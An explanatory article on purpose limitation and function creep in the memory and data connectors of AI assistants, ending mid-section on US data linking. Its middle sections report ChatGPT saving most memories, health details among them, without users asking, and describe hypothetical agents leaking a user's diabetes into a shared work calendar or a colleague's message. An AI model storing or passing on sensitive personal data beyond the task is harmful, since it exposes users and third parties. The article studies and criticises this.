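# Purpose limitation and function creep in the memory and data connectors of AI agents

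## What purpose limitation and function creep mean

Purpose limitation is a rule of data protection law that organisations may not use personal data for purposes incompatible with those they stated when collecting it. Function creep is a usually disapproving name for the spread of a system or its data to uses beyond the original purpose. Both ideas are older than AI assistants, but they matter for assistants because these can now remember what people tell them and read people's mail, calendars and files, so data someone provides for one task is available for many others.

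Suppose a woman named Ruth asks an AI assistant to plan a week of dinners and mentions that she has diabetes. Some months earlier, she connected her mailbox so the assistant could track grocery deliveries, and her work calendar so it would know which evenings she gets home late. The assistant saves a note about her diabetes, which improves the next week's menus. But the same note is also available when the assistant drafts a message to her manager, when the company behind the assistant looks for ways to sell advertising, and when a lawyer in a later dispute demands her records.

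Ruth's assistant is an AI agent, a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps and uses tools. The note is part of its persistent memory, which is information about a user or a past task that the system stores and feeds to the model in later sessions. The agent reaches her mailbox and calendar through connectors, which are authorised links that let it read or act in another service. The provider is the company that runs the agent and holds its stored data.

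### The rule in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets out the purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b). Organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process it further in a manner incompatible with them. The GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, had nearly the same wording. The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of European data protection authorities, gave a detailed official interpretation of the directive's wording in its *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013).

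A purpose is specified when its description is detailed enough to show which uses it does and does not cover. The organisation has to specify the purpose by the time it collects the data. The Working Party listed "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes" and "future research" among the descriptions that are usually too vague.

Explicit means that the organisation has expressed the purpose so clearly that its own staff, the regulators and the people concerned all understand it in the same way. The opposite is a hidden purpose. Clever drafting does not help here: where a privacy notice misleads, regulators have to reconstruct the real purpose from the facts and from what people could reasonably expect. (Legitimate, the remaining adjective, means lawful in the broadest sense, with employment and consumer law included.)

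The word "incompatible" leaves room for argument. The drafters banned incompatible uses rather than requiring compatible ones, so a different use may still be lawful, depending on a case-by-case test of factors such as the distance between the two purposes and the sensitivity of the data. The Working Party illustrated the range with a retailer that delivers a weekly box of organic vegetables. The retailer can obviously use a customer's address and bank details every week to deliver and charge. Sending her offers for organic dairy products needs some analysis, and so does passing her purchase history to a new organic butcher in the neighbourhood, though the answer may differ. The Working Party's example of plain incompatibility is secretly giving bigger discounts to customers who use a Windows PC than to those who use an Apple computer.

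Reusing Ruth's diabetes note for next week's menu is like making the next weekly delivery of the vegetable box. Using it to pick advertisements for glucose monitors is much further from the original purpose, and because the note concerns her health, fewer reuses count as compatible.

The original purpose is less clear. A general assistant's business doesn't suggest limits the way a vegetable retailer's does. If the provider describes the purpose as personalising Ruth's experience, almost any later use fits, and the phrase resembles the first item on the Working Party's list of vague ones. If the purpose was planning those particular dinners, even a welcome reminder to refill a prescription is a new use that needs justifying. The Working Party accepted that one overall purpose can cover several related operations, but warned against using a single broad purpose to cover only remotely related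 ones. A memory that serves every task could plausibly fit either description.

### Function creep and ordinary innovation

Function creep is not a statutory term, and for a long time it had no definition either. Hundreds of publications a year used the term, but Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defines it as a change to the proper activity of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". The proper activity is what the system is supposed to do. A transformative change alters the kind of thing the system does, whereas an ordinary extension only adds more of the same. The change is imperceptible because each step looks like an ordinary extension. This makes it contestable, since the system comes to do a different kind of thing without anyone having debated the change.

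Innovation also gives systems new functions, and most people welcome it. According to Koops, function creep differs because people are concerned both about the change itself and about the failure of those responsible to acknowledge it as a change that calls for discussion. Koops also notes that "creep" suggests slowness, stealth and uncanniness. Using the term is therefore always partly an accusation, and a request for the debate that was skipped.

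Other writers define function creep more broadly. *It all happened so slowly* (Dahl and Sætnan, 2009), a study of police DNA databases, uses the term for changes in how a technology is used, especially added uses. Lageson (2026), who studies how criminal records feed automated background checks, defines it in *Criminal Data Function Creep* as "the unintended use of data for another purpose".

Whether Ruth's assistant shows function creep depends on the definition. If it uses the diabetes note to choose a restaurant, that might already count under Lageson's wording but probably not under Koops's, since the assistant's purpose is still to help Ruth with her meals. Koops's definition would fit well if two years of small updates turned the meal planner into something that scores her health risks.

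Function creep and a breach of purpose limitation can each occur without the other. If a provider prominently announced that it would start using old health notes to target advertising, this would not be function creep in Koops's sense, because everyone could see the change, but it could well breach Article 5. Function creep can also become lawful if a legislature approves the new use after the fact.

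### Whether creep is inevitable

An old determinist view holds that surveillance technology spreads by its own logic. On this view, a database or camera system keeps gaining new uses until society puts an obstacle in its way, so only the obstacle needs explaining. Bøge and Lauritsen (2017), in *Reassembling surveillance creep*, report that this view still thrives in surveillance research despite repeated warnings against it.

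Dahl and Sætnan emphasise the role people play in function creep. As Bøge and Lauritsen summarise their argument, creep occurs because users are creative, because a surveillance technology is open to more than one interpretation, and because the "moral terrain" shifts once the technology is in place. Bøge and Lauritsen give people an even larger role. They argue that nothing spreads unless somebody takes it up, and that whoever does so has to align laws, machines and other people, which can be hard work.

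Their evidence is the Danish police DNA database, which opened in 2000 for a short list of serious crimes such as homicide, sexual assault and arson. Nobody had mentioned burglary in the six years of political debate beforehand, and the law barred the police from registering burglars. But the police on the island of Bornholm had a burglary problem, and they had noticed that burglars tended to leave cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles behind. A new laboratory technique could draw a profile from the saliva on a cigarette butt, where the old one needed visible blood or semen. Although the law kept identified burglars out of the database, it let the police register unidentified traces from any crime scene.

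So the Bornholm police collected the litter, had the DNA profiles from it stored, and compared them with blood samples from people they later charged. In early 2001 one suspect matched four stored profiles and faced 44 counts of burglary and theft. Other districts copied the method. By 2004 unidentified profiles from burglaries greatly outnumbered all the other profiles in the database combined, and in 2005 parliament changed the law so that the police could register burglars too.

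Bøge and Lauritsen compare this with an expansion that stalled. EU legislation from 2008 was supposed to let police in each member state search the other states' DNA databases by August 2011. Some countries had no database, and several governments could not get a majority for the necessary laws. National DNA profiles overlapped only partly, which raised the risk of false matches, and much of the software was home-made and could not communicate with other systems. Five years after the deadline, the network was only partly working.

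Two episodes from one country's database, chosen to illustrate a theory, cannot show how often function creep stalls. But they count against the idea that creep has its own momentum, since particular officers had to find a way to add burglars to the Danish database. The European episode is less reassuring than it first looks, because the delay came mainly from software that had to be replaced, which takes money and time. Connectors are built to remove that kind of technical obstacle between a mailbox, a calendar and a memory, so a new use of an agent's data may need much less aligning than a new use of a DNA profile did.

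In *Change as a trace of dominant norms* (2021), Kornweitz argues that algorithmic systems are built to be repurposed and that creep is how they normally work. Calling it function creep, in Kornweitz's view, wrongly implies that somebody had the system under control and that the new use was an accident. Kornweitz counts Koops among those who hold this standard view, and offers a case that his definition does not cover. The UN's World Food Programme, which keeps biometric data on aid recipients, announced a partnership with the American data company Palantir. Red Crescent workers in Syria then feared retribution from the Syrian government, which might suspect them of supplying data to American agencies. According to the Programme, Palantir had no access to personal data. The danger came from a use that people could imagine, even though what the system did had not changed.

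The point about repurposing is a strong one for a general assistant, which appeals to people because it does things nobody listed in advance. But taken to its extreme, it gives no way to tell bad reuse from good, and Ruth presumably wants some of each week's information to carry over to the next.

### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a way to tell them apart. It defines privacy as the flow of information according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, rather than as secrecy or control. Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) describes those norms using five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the transmission principle. Privacy in Context's *Interactive Glossary* explains the transmission principle as the condition that governs how the information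 flows, for instance that the recipient will keep a confidence or that a court has ordered disclosure. The analysis starts by identifying the social setting, such as health care or work, and then fills in the five parameters.

In each of the following flows the subject is Ruth and the information is her diabetes.

| Flow | Sender | Recipient | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth asks for dinner plans | Ruth | The assistant, and so its provider | Volunteered, for help with meals |
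| The assistant writes "diabetes clinic" in her work calendar | The assistant | Every colleague who can open the calendar | None that she agreed to |
| The provider shares her health interests to sell advertising | The provider | An advertiser | Commercial exchange |
| The provider answers a court order | The provider | Police or a litigant | Legal compulsion |

The subject is a separate parameter because the information may be about someone other than the user. If Ruth's sister emails her about a miscarriage, the mailbox connector brings in health information about someone who may never have used the assistant.

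The calendar entry is a realistic mistake. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), a proposal for making agents reason about recipients before they act, describes three ways an agent typically breaks the norms. It may pass on the protected fact, or more detail than the task needs. It may send the fact through a channel with too wide an audience (the paper's examples are calendar descriptions and group threads). Or it may leave the fact out but include enough context for the recipient to infer it, as when a message to a colleague moves a lunch "to fit Ruth's insulin". A filter that searches outgoing text for the word "diabetes" would miss that message.

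*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) applies the theory to persistent memory and calls the problem contextual migration. Even if Ruth volunteered the information and switched on the memory feature herself, so that nobody collected anything unlawfully, the harm still occurs when the information moves into a setting with different norms. *Beyond Disclosure* adds that the legal idea of purpose does not map perfectly onto the five parameters. If the assistant orders food for a team lunch and tells the office manager why Ruth needs a separate dish, the purpose is still planning a meal, but the recipient is wrong. Warning Ruth herself that a cold remedy she is about to order could affect her blood sugar is arguably a new purpose, yet few people would object to that flow.

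Researchers disagree about whether the theory can handle agents. A single instruction may set off actions in several services at once, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the relevant contexts and norms may then be hard to identify in advance. Agents also help shape the settings whose norms they are supposed to follow. Some researchers think the basic intuition is sound and only its application has to change, while others would supplement or replace the theory. The norms are clear enough for Ruth's calendar but much less clear for a shared assistant in a team's chat, where nobody has yet settled what it may repeat.

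### Who reuses the data

A secondary use is any use of data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, whether lawful or not. Surveillance use is a narrower category that covers monitoring, profiling or investigating people for purposes other than the task they gave the data for. Whether a secondary use is also a surveillance use depends a good deal on who is doing it.

The agent itself may carry the diabetes note from meal planning into the work calendar. This can happen without anyone at the provider deciding that it should, perhaps only because the agent misjudged what was relevant. It is secondary use, but not usually surveillance. The provider may also reuse the note as a matter of policy, to train models or choose advertisements. In that case the company has made a decision that it can state, defend or reverse. Police with a warrant, an opponent in a lawsuit, or an employer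 that administers the account may also obtain the note. These outsiders had no part in the original exchange, and they may get the data against the wishes of both Ruth and the provider.

Commercial profiling and state investigation should be judged separately, though both count as surveillance use and critics often conflate them. A company profiles people for gain, so the relevant questions are about notice, consent and compatibility. A state can compel disclosure and detain people based on what it finds, but it may also have a good reason and a judge's approval. The law also treats the two differently. Legislation can restrict purpose limitation under set conditions, and Kornweitz observes that the broad mandates of police and intelligence agencies let them override it in the name of national security. A police search unrelated to meal planning could therefore be lawful, and should be assessed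 on whether its safeguards were adequate.

Safeguards can also weaken while the purpose stays the same. The legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi describes a Swedish example in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022). In 2008 parliament let the country's signals intelligence agency tap fibre-optic cables that cross the border, and after a public outcry the government kept the police and the security service from directing the collection. In 2013 both gained that power, on condition that they receive nothing about matters under criminal investigation. In 2019 a ban on using the material within criminal investigations replaced that condition. Naarttijärvi calls such steps safeguard rollbacks rather than function creep, because the aim of the surveillance remains largely the same. A third kind of change happens without a new law, when an old power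 reveals more as technology improves. An order for someone's stored conversations with an assistant could be an example, if a court treated them like any other business record.

The same data can serve several uses, even when each use is judged separately. Police can also demand a note that a provider keeps for advertising. Data moves from the state to commercial use too, as with the criminal records in Lageson's study, which originated with the state and are now used in automated background screening.

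## How agents collect data through memory and connectors

A language model does not retain information between sessions. If Ruth mentions her diabetes in January and the assistant takes it into account in March, other software has stored the fact and put it back into the model's input. How that software selects, stores and fetches information largely determines in which later tasks the assistant can use the fact.

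### From a remark to the model's input

Suppose Ruth types, "Plan five cheap dinners. I have diabetes and get home late on Tuesdays." In ChatGPT's older saved-memory feature, the model can call a tool named "bio" while it answers. It passes the tool a short note in its own words, perhaps "User has diabetes", and the tool adds the note to Ruth's account. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed this process from users' exported records. The model selects and summarises the fact in one step, and the summary may leave out why she mentioned it. One real user asked for cheap meals that would give more energy, and ChatGPT recorded this as a fact about him: he "wants to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet".

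Agents can store such notes in several ways, which Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey in *From Storage to Experience*. The simplest is a running log that drops its oldest entries first. Other systems use database tables or networks of linked facts. A vector store converts each note into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When Ruth makes a new request, the system converts that as well and fetches the notes closest to it. A standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

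$$\text{sim}(q, v) = \frac{q \cdot v}{\|q\|\,\|v\|}$$

Here *q* is the embedding of the request and *v* the embedding of a note. The result is 1 when the two point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. Some systems also favour recent notes, or notes with a high importance score.

Luo and colleagues write the retrieval step as $m_t = \text{Retrieve}(M, o_t)$, where *M* is everything in the store and $o_t$ is the latest input, such as Ruth's request. The model then chooses its next action based on its standing instructions, that input and the retrieved notes $m_t$.

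Neither formula has a term for purpose. If Ruth wants help with a message to her manager about regular meal breaks, the system will probably fetch the diabetes note because it is close in meaning. The model may still leave the diabetes out of the message, but that depends on its judgment. Outdated facts cause a similar problem, because a fact can stay close in meaning to a request long after it has stopped being true.

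### Notes, histories and files

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes like the one above. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the notes tended to become outdated, and the system relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which draws on many past conversations and selects what to keep for future ones. OpenAI rebuilt the memory feature around this process in June 2026. The process also updates stored memories, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

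For Ruth, a saved note is one sentence she can find and delete. A synthesis of her whole history is more likely to be up to date but harder to trace. It could combine details from separate conversations, such as the diabetes from one about dinners and the late Tuesdays from one about work, and it can change without her doing anything.

Anthropic's Claude uses two other designs side by side. One is a search over past chats. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes it as retrieval-augmented generation, which means that the system looks up relevant text and gives it to the model along with the request. The search appears in the conversation as a tool call, and the answer links back to the chats it drew on. Nobody has to decide in advance what to keep, but nearly everything Ruth has typed outside a project stays within reach. (A project is a folder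 of related chats and files.)

The other design is a set of short text files sorted by topic, which the model updates as the user chats. Anthropic introduced it in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Users can open and edit each file, and this is probably the easiest of the four designs to inspect. Both corrections and unnoticed mistakes carry over to every later conversation.

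### What the memories contain

Outside researchers can rarely inspect these stores because the providers hold them. Dash and colleagues got access through the GDPR's right of access, which entitles people to a copy of their own data. They recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each user had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, and each obtained and donated their records. The records contained 2,050 saved memories from 65 of the users.

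The model wrote 96% of these memories without any detectable request from the user. The researchers searched users' messages for terms such as "remember", "note that" and "save", and found only 84 requests. They may have missed some, because the terms they list are all English and 30 of the 65 users wrote mostly in other languages. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that users requested few of these memories.

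The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the contents. It labeled 28% of the memories as containing personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% as containing data in the law's specially protected categories, such as health, religion and sexuality. Among users, 54% had at least one memory in a protected category, and 35% had at least one about health. OpenAI had said it trained ChatGPT not to proactively store sensitive details.

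The 28% is a rough figure. When two of the researchers labelled 100 memories by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o only 74% of the time. The legal definition is also broader than the one this figure reflects. It covers any information relating to an identifiable person, so a note attached to Ruth's account would arguably count even if it recorded only that she likes short answers. The 28% is better understood as the share of memories with plainly identifying content, such as a name or an occupation.

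The study also reports psychological information in 52% of the memories. This broad category includes both a note that a user "has been feeling lonely at times" and one that a user had not known what a Gantt chart was. Of these memories, 73% recorded desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals, and only 14% recorded emotions.

GPT-4o judged that 77% of the memories restated or paraphrased something the user had said, and that another 14% followed logically from it. The remaining 9% had weak support or none. For instance, after a user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. This kind of inference is fairly safe for music, but riskier when someone asks about the symptoms of a disease on behalf of a relative.

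Dash and colleagues also trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking and ran them on messages that had produced no memory. If every message had produced one, the share containing personal data would have risen from 28% to between 32% and 35%. As a remedy, they propose rewording a message before the user sends it, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a request for quitting strategies. In a test on about 36 messages, at least 94% of the rewrites revealed less about the user, and the answers stayed similar.

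The study's eighty paid volunteers cannot represent ChatGPT's users worldwide. Most were from the United States and western Europe, and nearly three-quarters were men. Participants also needed 100 conversations, which favoured heavier users. The study covers only the notes saved by the bio tool, so its percentages do not describe the synthesised memory OpenAI introduced later.

Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* gives a milder impression, based on a larger and more international collection of 12,112 memories from 766 users, including people in India, Brazil and Pakistan. About 65% of the memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit. Only 0.6% showed any sign that the user had asked for them, which supports the earlier finding about who writes the memories.

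The findings of "52% psychological" and "65% mundane" conflict less than they appear to, because the same memory can fit both categories. A note that someone wants concise replies counts as a desire, and therefore as psychological, under the first scheme and as a mundane preference under the second. Garimella also found a few clearly sensitive memories. Twenty-three contained medical details, some listing drugs by name and dose, and two contained working credentials, one of them a student's database password.

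About 5.8% of the memories, belonging to more than a quarter of the users, also identified someone else, such as a child, a former partner or a colleague. Among the 577 users with at least three memories, Garimella rated 83% at medium risk of re-identification and 2.3% at high risk, based on combinations of ordinary details such as a name, an employer and a city. He calls the work a first pass and warns that the results may not be fully correct, since an AI model did the labelling and the analysis took only a few hours. The exact percentages therefore deserve less weight than the kinds of content he found.

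### What a connector can reach

Ruth connected her mailbox so that the assistant could track grocery deliveries. She signed in to Google and approved a list of permissions on a consent screen. Google then issued an access token, a credential that the assistant provider's software sends with each request for her mail. Each token has one or more scopes, which limit what its holder may do.

Anthropic's setup guide for Claude Tag, one of its products for organisations, gives "drive.readonly" as an example of a scope. The scope names a resource (Google Drive) and an operation (reading), but it does not state a purpose or specify particular files. Anthropic explains that when someone connects by signing in, the connector can reach whatever that account can access.

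A scope for reading mail therefore covers the supermarket's delivery notices, letters from Ruth's clinic and her sister's news about the miscarriage. When Ruth asks where her groceries are, the model writes a query, perhaps a search for the supermarket's name. Google returns the matching messages, and the provider's software adds them to the model's input. That query is narrow, but the token would also permit a search for "biopsy". Anthropic promises in *Use Google Workspace connectors* that Claude will open this data only when a request needs it, and will retrieve the minimum. This resembles a purpose limit, but Google's permission system does not enforce it, so it depends on the model's behaviour and Anthropic's word.

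The consent screen can also cover more than the first task needs. Google's screen for Claude includes sending email, because Claude can send and forward messages as well as read them. By default, Claude asks for approval before it sends anything. In Auto mode, an automated check looks for risky actions instead, though Anthropic acknowledges that it can miss some. For ChatGPT, OpenAI requests the scopes that the enabled actions require. So the breadth of the permission depends on which features are enabled rather than on what the user intends to do.

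Approval settings work in much the same way. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists options that run from "Always ask" through "Allow read actions" and "Allow low-risk actions" to "Allow all actions". These options sort actions by type and risk. Once Ruth allows reading, the assistant can look for a delivery slot or signs of illness without asking her again.

Data also flows out through connectors. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may share relevant parts of the conversation with an app it uses and, if memory is on, relevant memories. The app may also receive the user's IP address and approximate location. If Ruth connected a supermarket's app to order the ingredients, the supermarket could learn about her diabetes and would handle that information under its own privacy policy.

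Agents can collect some data without waiting for a user to ask a question. OpenAI lets eligible users set up tasks that run whenever a new message arrives in Gmail, with conditions on the sender or subject. If an organisation's administrators turn on syncing, ChatGPT indexes selected content in advance. Without syncing, ChatGPT makes a one-time request each time a user asks for something, according to OpenAI's guidance for school districts.

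Many connectors now use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. A service such as a mail provider runs a server that offers a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The assistant's software shows this list to the model, which picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The server then returns a result to the model. One server can work with many assistants, and OpenAI's *Connected apps* lists the protocol as one way to build apps for ChatGPT.

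Copies of the email remain after the groceries arrive. Anthropic stores retrieved data with the chat and deletes it when the user deletes the chat, but it keeps memory entries that came from that chat. In some workplace and university versions of ChatGPT, authorised administrators can see activity records that may include the request sent to an app and information about the response. Disconnecting the mailbox stops future access but does not remove any of these copies.

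### What users can see, separate and delete

The providers have added more controls during 2026, and the controls differ in what they cover. The table shows the controls for consumer accounts as of late 2026, except for Google's connection settings, which are shown as of March.

| Provider | Starting position | What the user can inspect | How the user can keep uses apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Varies by plan and region; memory can draw on chats, files and connected Gmail | A summary that may omit details, and a partial list of sources under some answers | Temporary chats; memory confined to one project, where available |
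| Google | App connections are optional; once set up, personalisation is on in each new chat | A memory summary, introduced in November | Choice of apps; a switch for each chat; temporary chats |
| Anthropic | Memory on; sensitive topics off | Every topic file | Incognito chats; switches for each chat and each project |

To remove every mention of her diabetes from ChatGPT, Ruth would have to delete it from the memory summary, saved memories, current and archived chats, stored files, and any connected app that contains it, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. OpenAI may then keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. The "Don't mention this again" button makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a subject but doesn't delete the source. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats either, and ChatGPT can create new memories from them if Ruth turns memory back on.

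Google's version connects the most varied data because Google already runs so many of the services involved. Its Personal Intelligence feature lets the Gemini assistant draw on Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube history, and activity in Search, Maps and Shopping. In March 2026 the feature was open to adults in the United States who paid for a Google AI plan. To connect Photos, they had to turn on face grouping and mark which face was theirs. Google says the feature offers insight into users' relationships as well as users themselves, so by design it includes people who never chose to take part.

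Users can turn off personalisation for a single Gemini chat, but Google still saves the conversation and can use it to personalise other chats. To delete a fact that came from a connected app, they have to disconnect the app, which could otherwise supply the fact again, and delete any old chats that may still contain it. Since November users have had a page for viewing, correcting and deleting what Gemini remembers. Google officially offers it to paying adults in the United States, although Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* that it also worked on a free account elsewhere.

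Memories can now also move between companies. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* gives users a prompt to paste into a rival assistant. The assistant replies with what it has stored about them, and they paste that reply into Gemini. They can also upload their entire chat history. Google saves imported chats to the user's activity record and uses that data to improve its services, including by training AI models. A note that ChatGPT wrote to plan Ruth's dinners could then become training material at another company. Ruth would have started the transfer herself, but her sister, if she appears in the chats, would have had no say. As of April 2026, Google did not offer the import in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

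Of the three, only Anthropic has published defaults that would keep Ruth's diabetes out of memory from the start. Claude does not store information about health, religion, politics or similar subjects unless the user turns on a setting for them, and it then shows a notice each time it saves such information. Anthropic gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude would take into account when planning meals. Claude does not save some facts, including immigration status and criminal history, even if the user asks. These are the company's descriptions of its own product, and the ChatGPT records are a reason to want outside measurements of Claude too.

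Defaults can also change within months. In August 2026 Anthropic described each project's memory as separate from other projects and from ordinary chats. By late November, Claude could by default use what it had learned in a project in chats outside it, and users had to turn off a setting on the project's page to keep it fully separate. This change is probably an ordinary extension by Koops's definition, because the memory still helps the same person with her tasks. It matters more under contextual integrity, because someone may have created a project precisely to keep her medical appointments away from her work.

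Other changes over the same months gave users more control. Anthropic added the memory switch for single chats, and it now designs Claude to save nothing from chats that have used linked financial accounts. Employees, however, now have less control when their organisation turns memory off. In August, doing so deleted every member's entries at once. Under the November rules, the entries remain, and employees cannot view or delete them while memory is off.

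## How identity numbers and databases acquired new uses

AI providers can change what a memory covers within months. Government identity systems have changed more slowly and left more records, so it is easier to see who added each new use and what, if anything, stopped it.

### Why a shared identifier attracts new uses

To combine two sets of records about people, someone has to work out which entries refer to the same person. Names are unreliable for this because different people can share one. *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009), a history from the US Social Security Administration's research office, repeats a 1930s report that creditors and courts confused New York City's Fred Smiths so often that the Smiths formed "Fred Smiths, Incorporated" to sort out the mistakes. If both sets of records use the same unique number for each person, a clerk or a computer can match them directly.

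Ten agencies that each keep a database form 45 pairs. Without a shared identifier, each pair needs its own matching effort. If all ten adopt the same number, every pair becomes linkable, and an eleventh agency that adopts it adds ten more links. Joining takes roughly the same effort for each agency, but the benefit grows with every agency that has already joined. Newcomers also save the expense of issuing their own numbers, since most people already have the shared one.

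This arithmetic covers only what is technically possible. Laws, budgets and incompatible software can still keep databases from being connected, as they did with the European police DNA network.

Ruth's account with her assistant links her records in a similar way on a small scale. Her mailbox, calendar and the note about her diabetes are all attached to one login, so nobody has to work out whether the Ruth in the clinic's letter is the Ruth in the calendar.

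### The Social Security number

The Social Security Board, which ran the new US pension scheme, created the Social Security number in 1936 to track workers' earnings and calculate their benefits. Many workers wanted to know what would happen to the details on the application form. The Board promised to keep them confidential and to limit access to government employees who needed them for their duties under the Social Security Act. In June 1937 it made this pledge its first regulation.

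The pledge protected the Board's files but did not stop others from asking workers for their numbers. Almost from the start, state unemployment agencies used the numbers to identify people, and some employers preferred applicants who already had one. Within months the Board was issuing numbers to anyone who applied, although the pension scheme excluded about 40% of workers. As this outside demand led more people to get numbers, the numbers became more useful to other organizations.

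In 1943 President Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use the Social Security number in any new system of permanent account numbers for individuals. Agencies were slow to comply, and the number spread widely only in the 1960s, when they began to computerise their records, which made the order less expensive to follow. The table lists some later uses from the Social Security Administration's chronology.

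| Year | New use | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Federal employees' records | Civil Service Commission |
| 1962 | Tax reporting | Internal Revenue Service, under a 1961 law |
| 1966 | Veterans' hospital records | Veterans Administration |
| 1970 | Customers of banks and securities dealers | Congress |
| 1976 | Driver's licences and state taxes | Congress, which left the choice to the states |
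| 1988 | Blood donors, and parents registering a birth | Congress |
| 2004 | Checking new voters who have no driver's licence | Congress, in a 2002 law |

Executive bodies made most of the decisions to expand the use of the Social Security number before 1970. Congress made nearly all of them afterwards, against official advice. In 1971 a Social Security Administration task force recommended doing nothing to promote the number as an identifier, and in 1973 a report from the agency's parent department concluded that a national identifier was undesirable and that this number was unsuitable as one. The Privacy Act of 1974 barred government bodies from denying people a right or benefit for refusing to give the number, but it exempted uses required by federal law, and Congress kept adding such requirements.

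The Social Security number was unsuitable as proof of identity partly because anyone could copy it. In 1938 a manufacturer sold wallets containing a sample card printed with the real number of an executive's secretary, and 5,755 people were using her number as their own by 1943. Businesses still came to accept knowing someone's number as evidence of identity, which made the numbers valuable to thieves.

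The federal government later cut back some uses of the Social Security number. In 1999 Congress repealed requirements to show the number on driver's licences and some other documents. In 2008 President Bush rescinded Roosevelt's order and made the number optional for new federal account systems, but by then many statutes required it.

### Aadhaar

India's Aadhaar is a twelve-digit number tied to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. The government created the issuing authority by executive notification in 2009, and the first residents received numbers in 2010. The main public justification was welfare, because some subsidies were going to duplicate or invented claimants while many poor people had no papers to prove who they were. The chief limit at the start was that enrolment was voluntary. In December 2010, the finance ministry let banks accept an Aadhaar letter as proof of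 identity, an early use outside welfare.

India's Supreme Court tried to limit the Aadhaar identity system to welfare while it considered a legal challenge. In 2013 it ordered that nobody should suffer for lacking a number. In August 2015 it confined Aadhaar to distributing food, kerosene and cooking gas, and two months later it added a few programmes such as pensions and rural employment. Parliament then passed the Aadhaar Act of 2016, whose title refers to delivering subsidies, benefits and services. But section 57 allowed the state or any company to use the number to establish identity "for any purpose" under a law or contract.

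Ministries soon made the number compulsory in practice for much of ordinary life. In March 2017 the telecoms department told phone companies to re-verify every subscriber through Aadhaar. In June the government amended the money-laundering rules so that customers who did not link their bank accounts to Aadhaar would lose access to them.

The Supreme Court ruled on these uses in September 2018, in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*. The judges voted four to one to uphold Aadhaar for state welfare and income tax. The majority struck down the part of section 57 that let private companies demand authentication. It also found the bank rule disproportionate, because the rule treated every account holder as a suspected money launderer, and rejected the phone order because no law authorised it. Justice Chandrachud dissented and would have struck down the whole Act. He held that the government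 should not have passed it as a money bill, a procedure that prevents the upper house from blocking legislation.

Private use returned within a year of the judgment, when a 2019 amendment let banks and phone companies offer Aadhaar as one way to prove identity, provided that customers could choose another. In January 2025 the electronics ministry changed its rules so that private bodies in other sectors could apply to use Aadhaar authentication for services in the public interest. The judgment still prevents banks from freezing an account because the customer hasn't supplied an Aadhaar number. But if businesses everywhere offer Aadhaar, even as an option, each new business has a reason to adopt it too.

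### Eurodac

Eurodac, the European Union's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, began with a much tighter legal limit. EU rules assign each asylum application to one country, often the one the person entered first. A 2000 regulation set up the database to help identify that country, and allowed its fingerprints to be used only for that purpose. It began operating in January 2003. The shared identifier is the fingerprint, which cannot be reissued like a number and which police forces already collect at crime scenes.

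Interior ministers asked in 2007 for police access to Eurodac, the EU's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, and the European Commission proposed it in 2009. That proposal lapsed when a new treaty changed the EU's legislative procedures. The Commission left police access out of its 2010 draft but restored it in 2012. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's institutions, objected that nobody had shown it was necessary. The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted it anyway in June 2013, and it took effect in July 2015.

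In the preamble to the 2013 regulation, the legislators acknowledged that police access changed Eurodac's original purpose, and they attached conditions to that access. Police may search only in a specific case of terrorism or other serious crime, with reasonable grounds to think the search will help. They must first try other sources, including their own national fingerprint records.

The EU widened Eurodac again in a 2024 regulation, most of which was set to apply from June 2026. Eurodac's purposes now include controlling irregular migration and helping to return people. The database adds facial images, names and copies of identity documents to the fingerprints, and the minimum age for inclusion falls from 14 to six. Records of people caught crossing a border irregularly stay in the database for five years, up from 18 months. Opposition had delayed police access by several years, but the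 EU has not reversed either expansion.

### US federal data linking in 2025 and 2026

Congress created the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements program (SAVE) in 1986 to check the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for certain public benefits. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., explains in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) that SAVE mainly searched the immigration authorities' own files for nearly four decades. Officials generally looked up one person at a time by immigration identifier and could not search by Social Security number. SAVE ordinarily had no information on people born in the United States.

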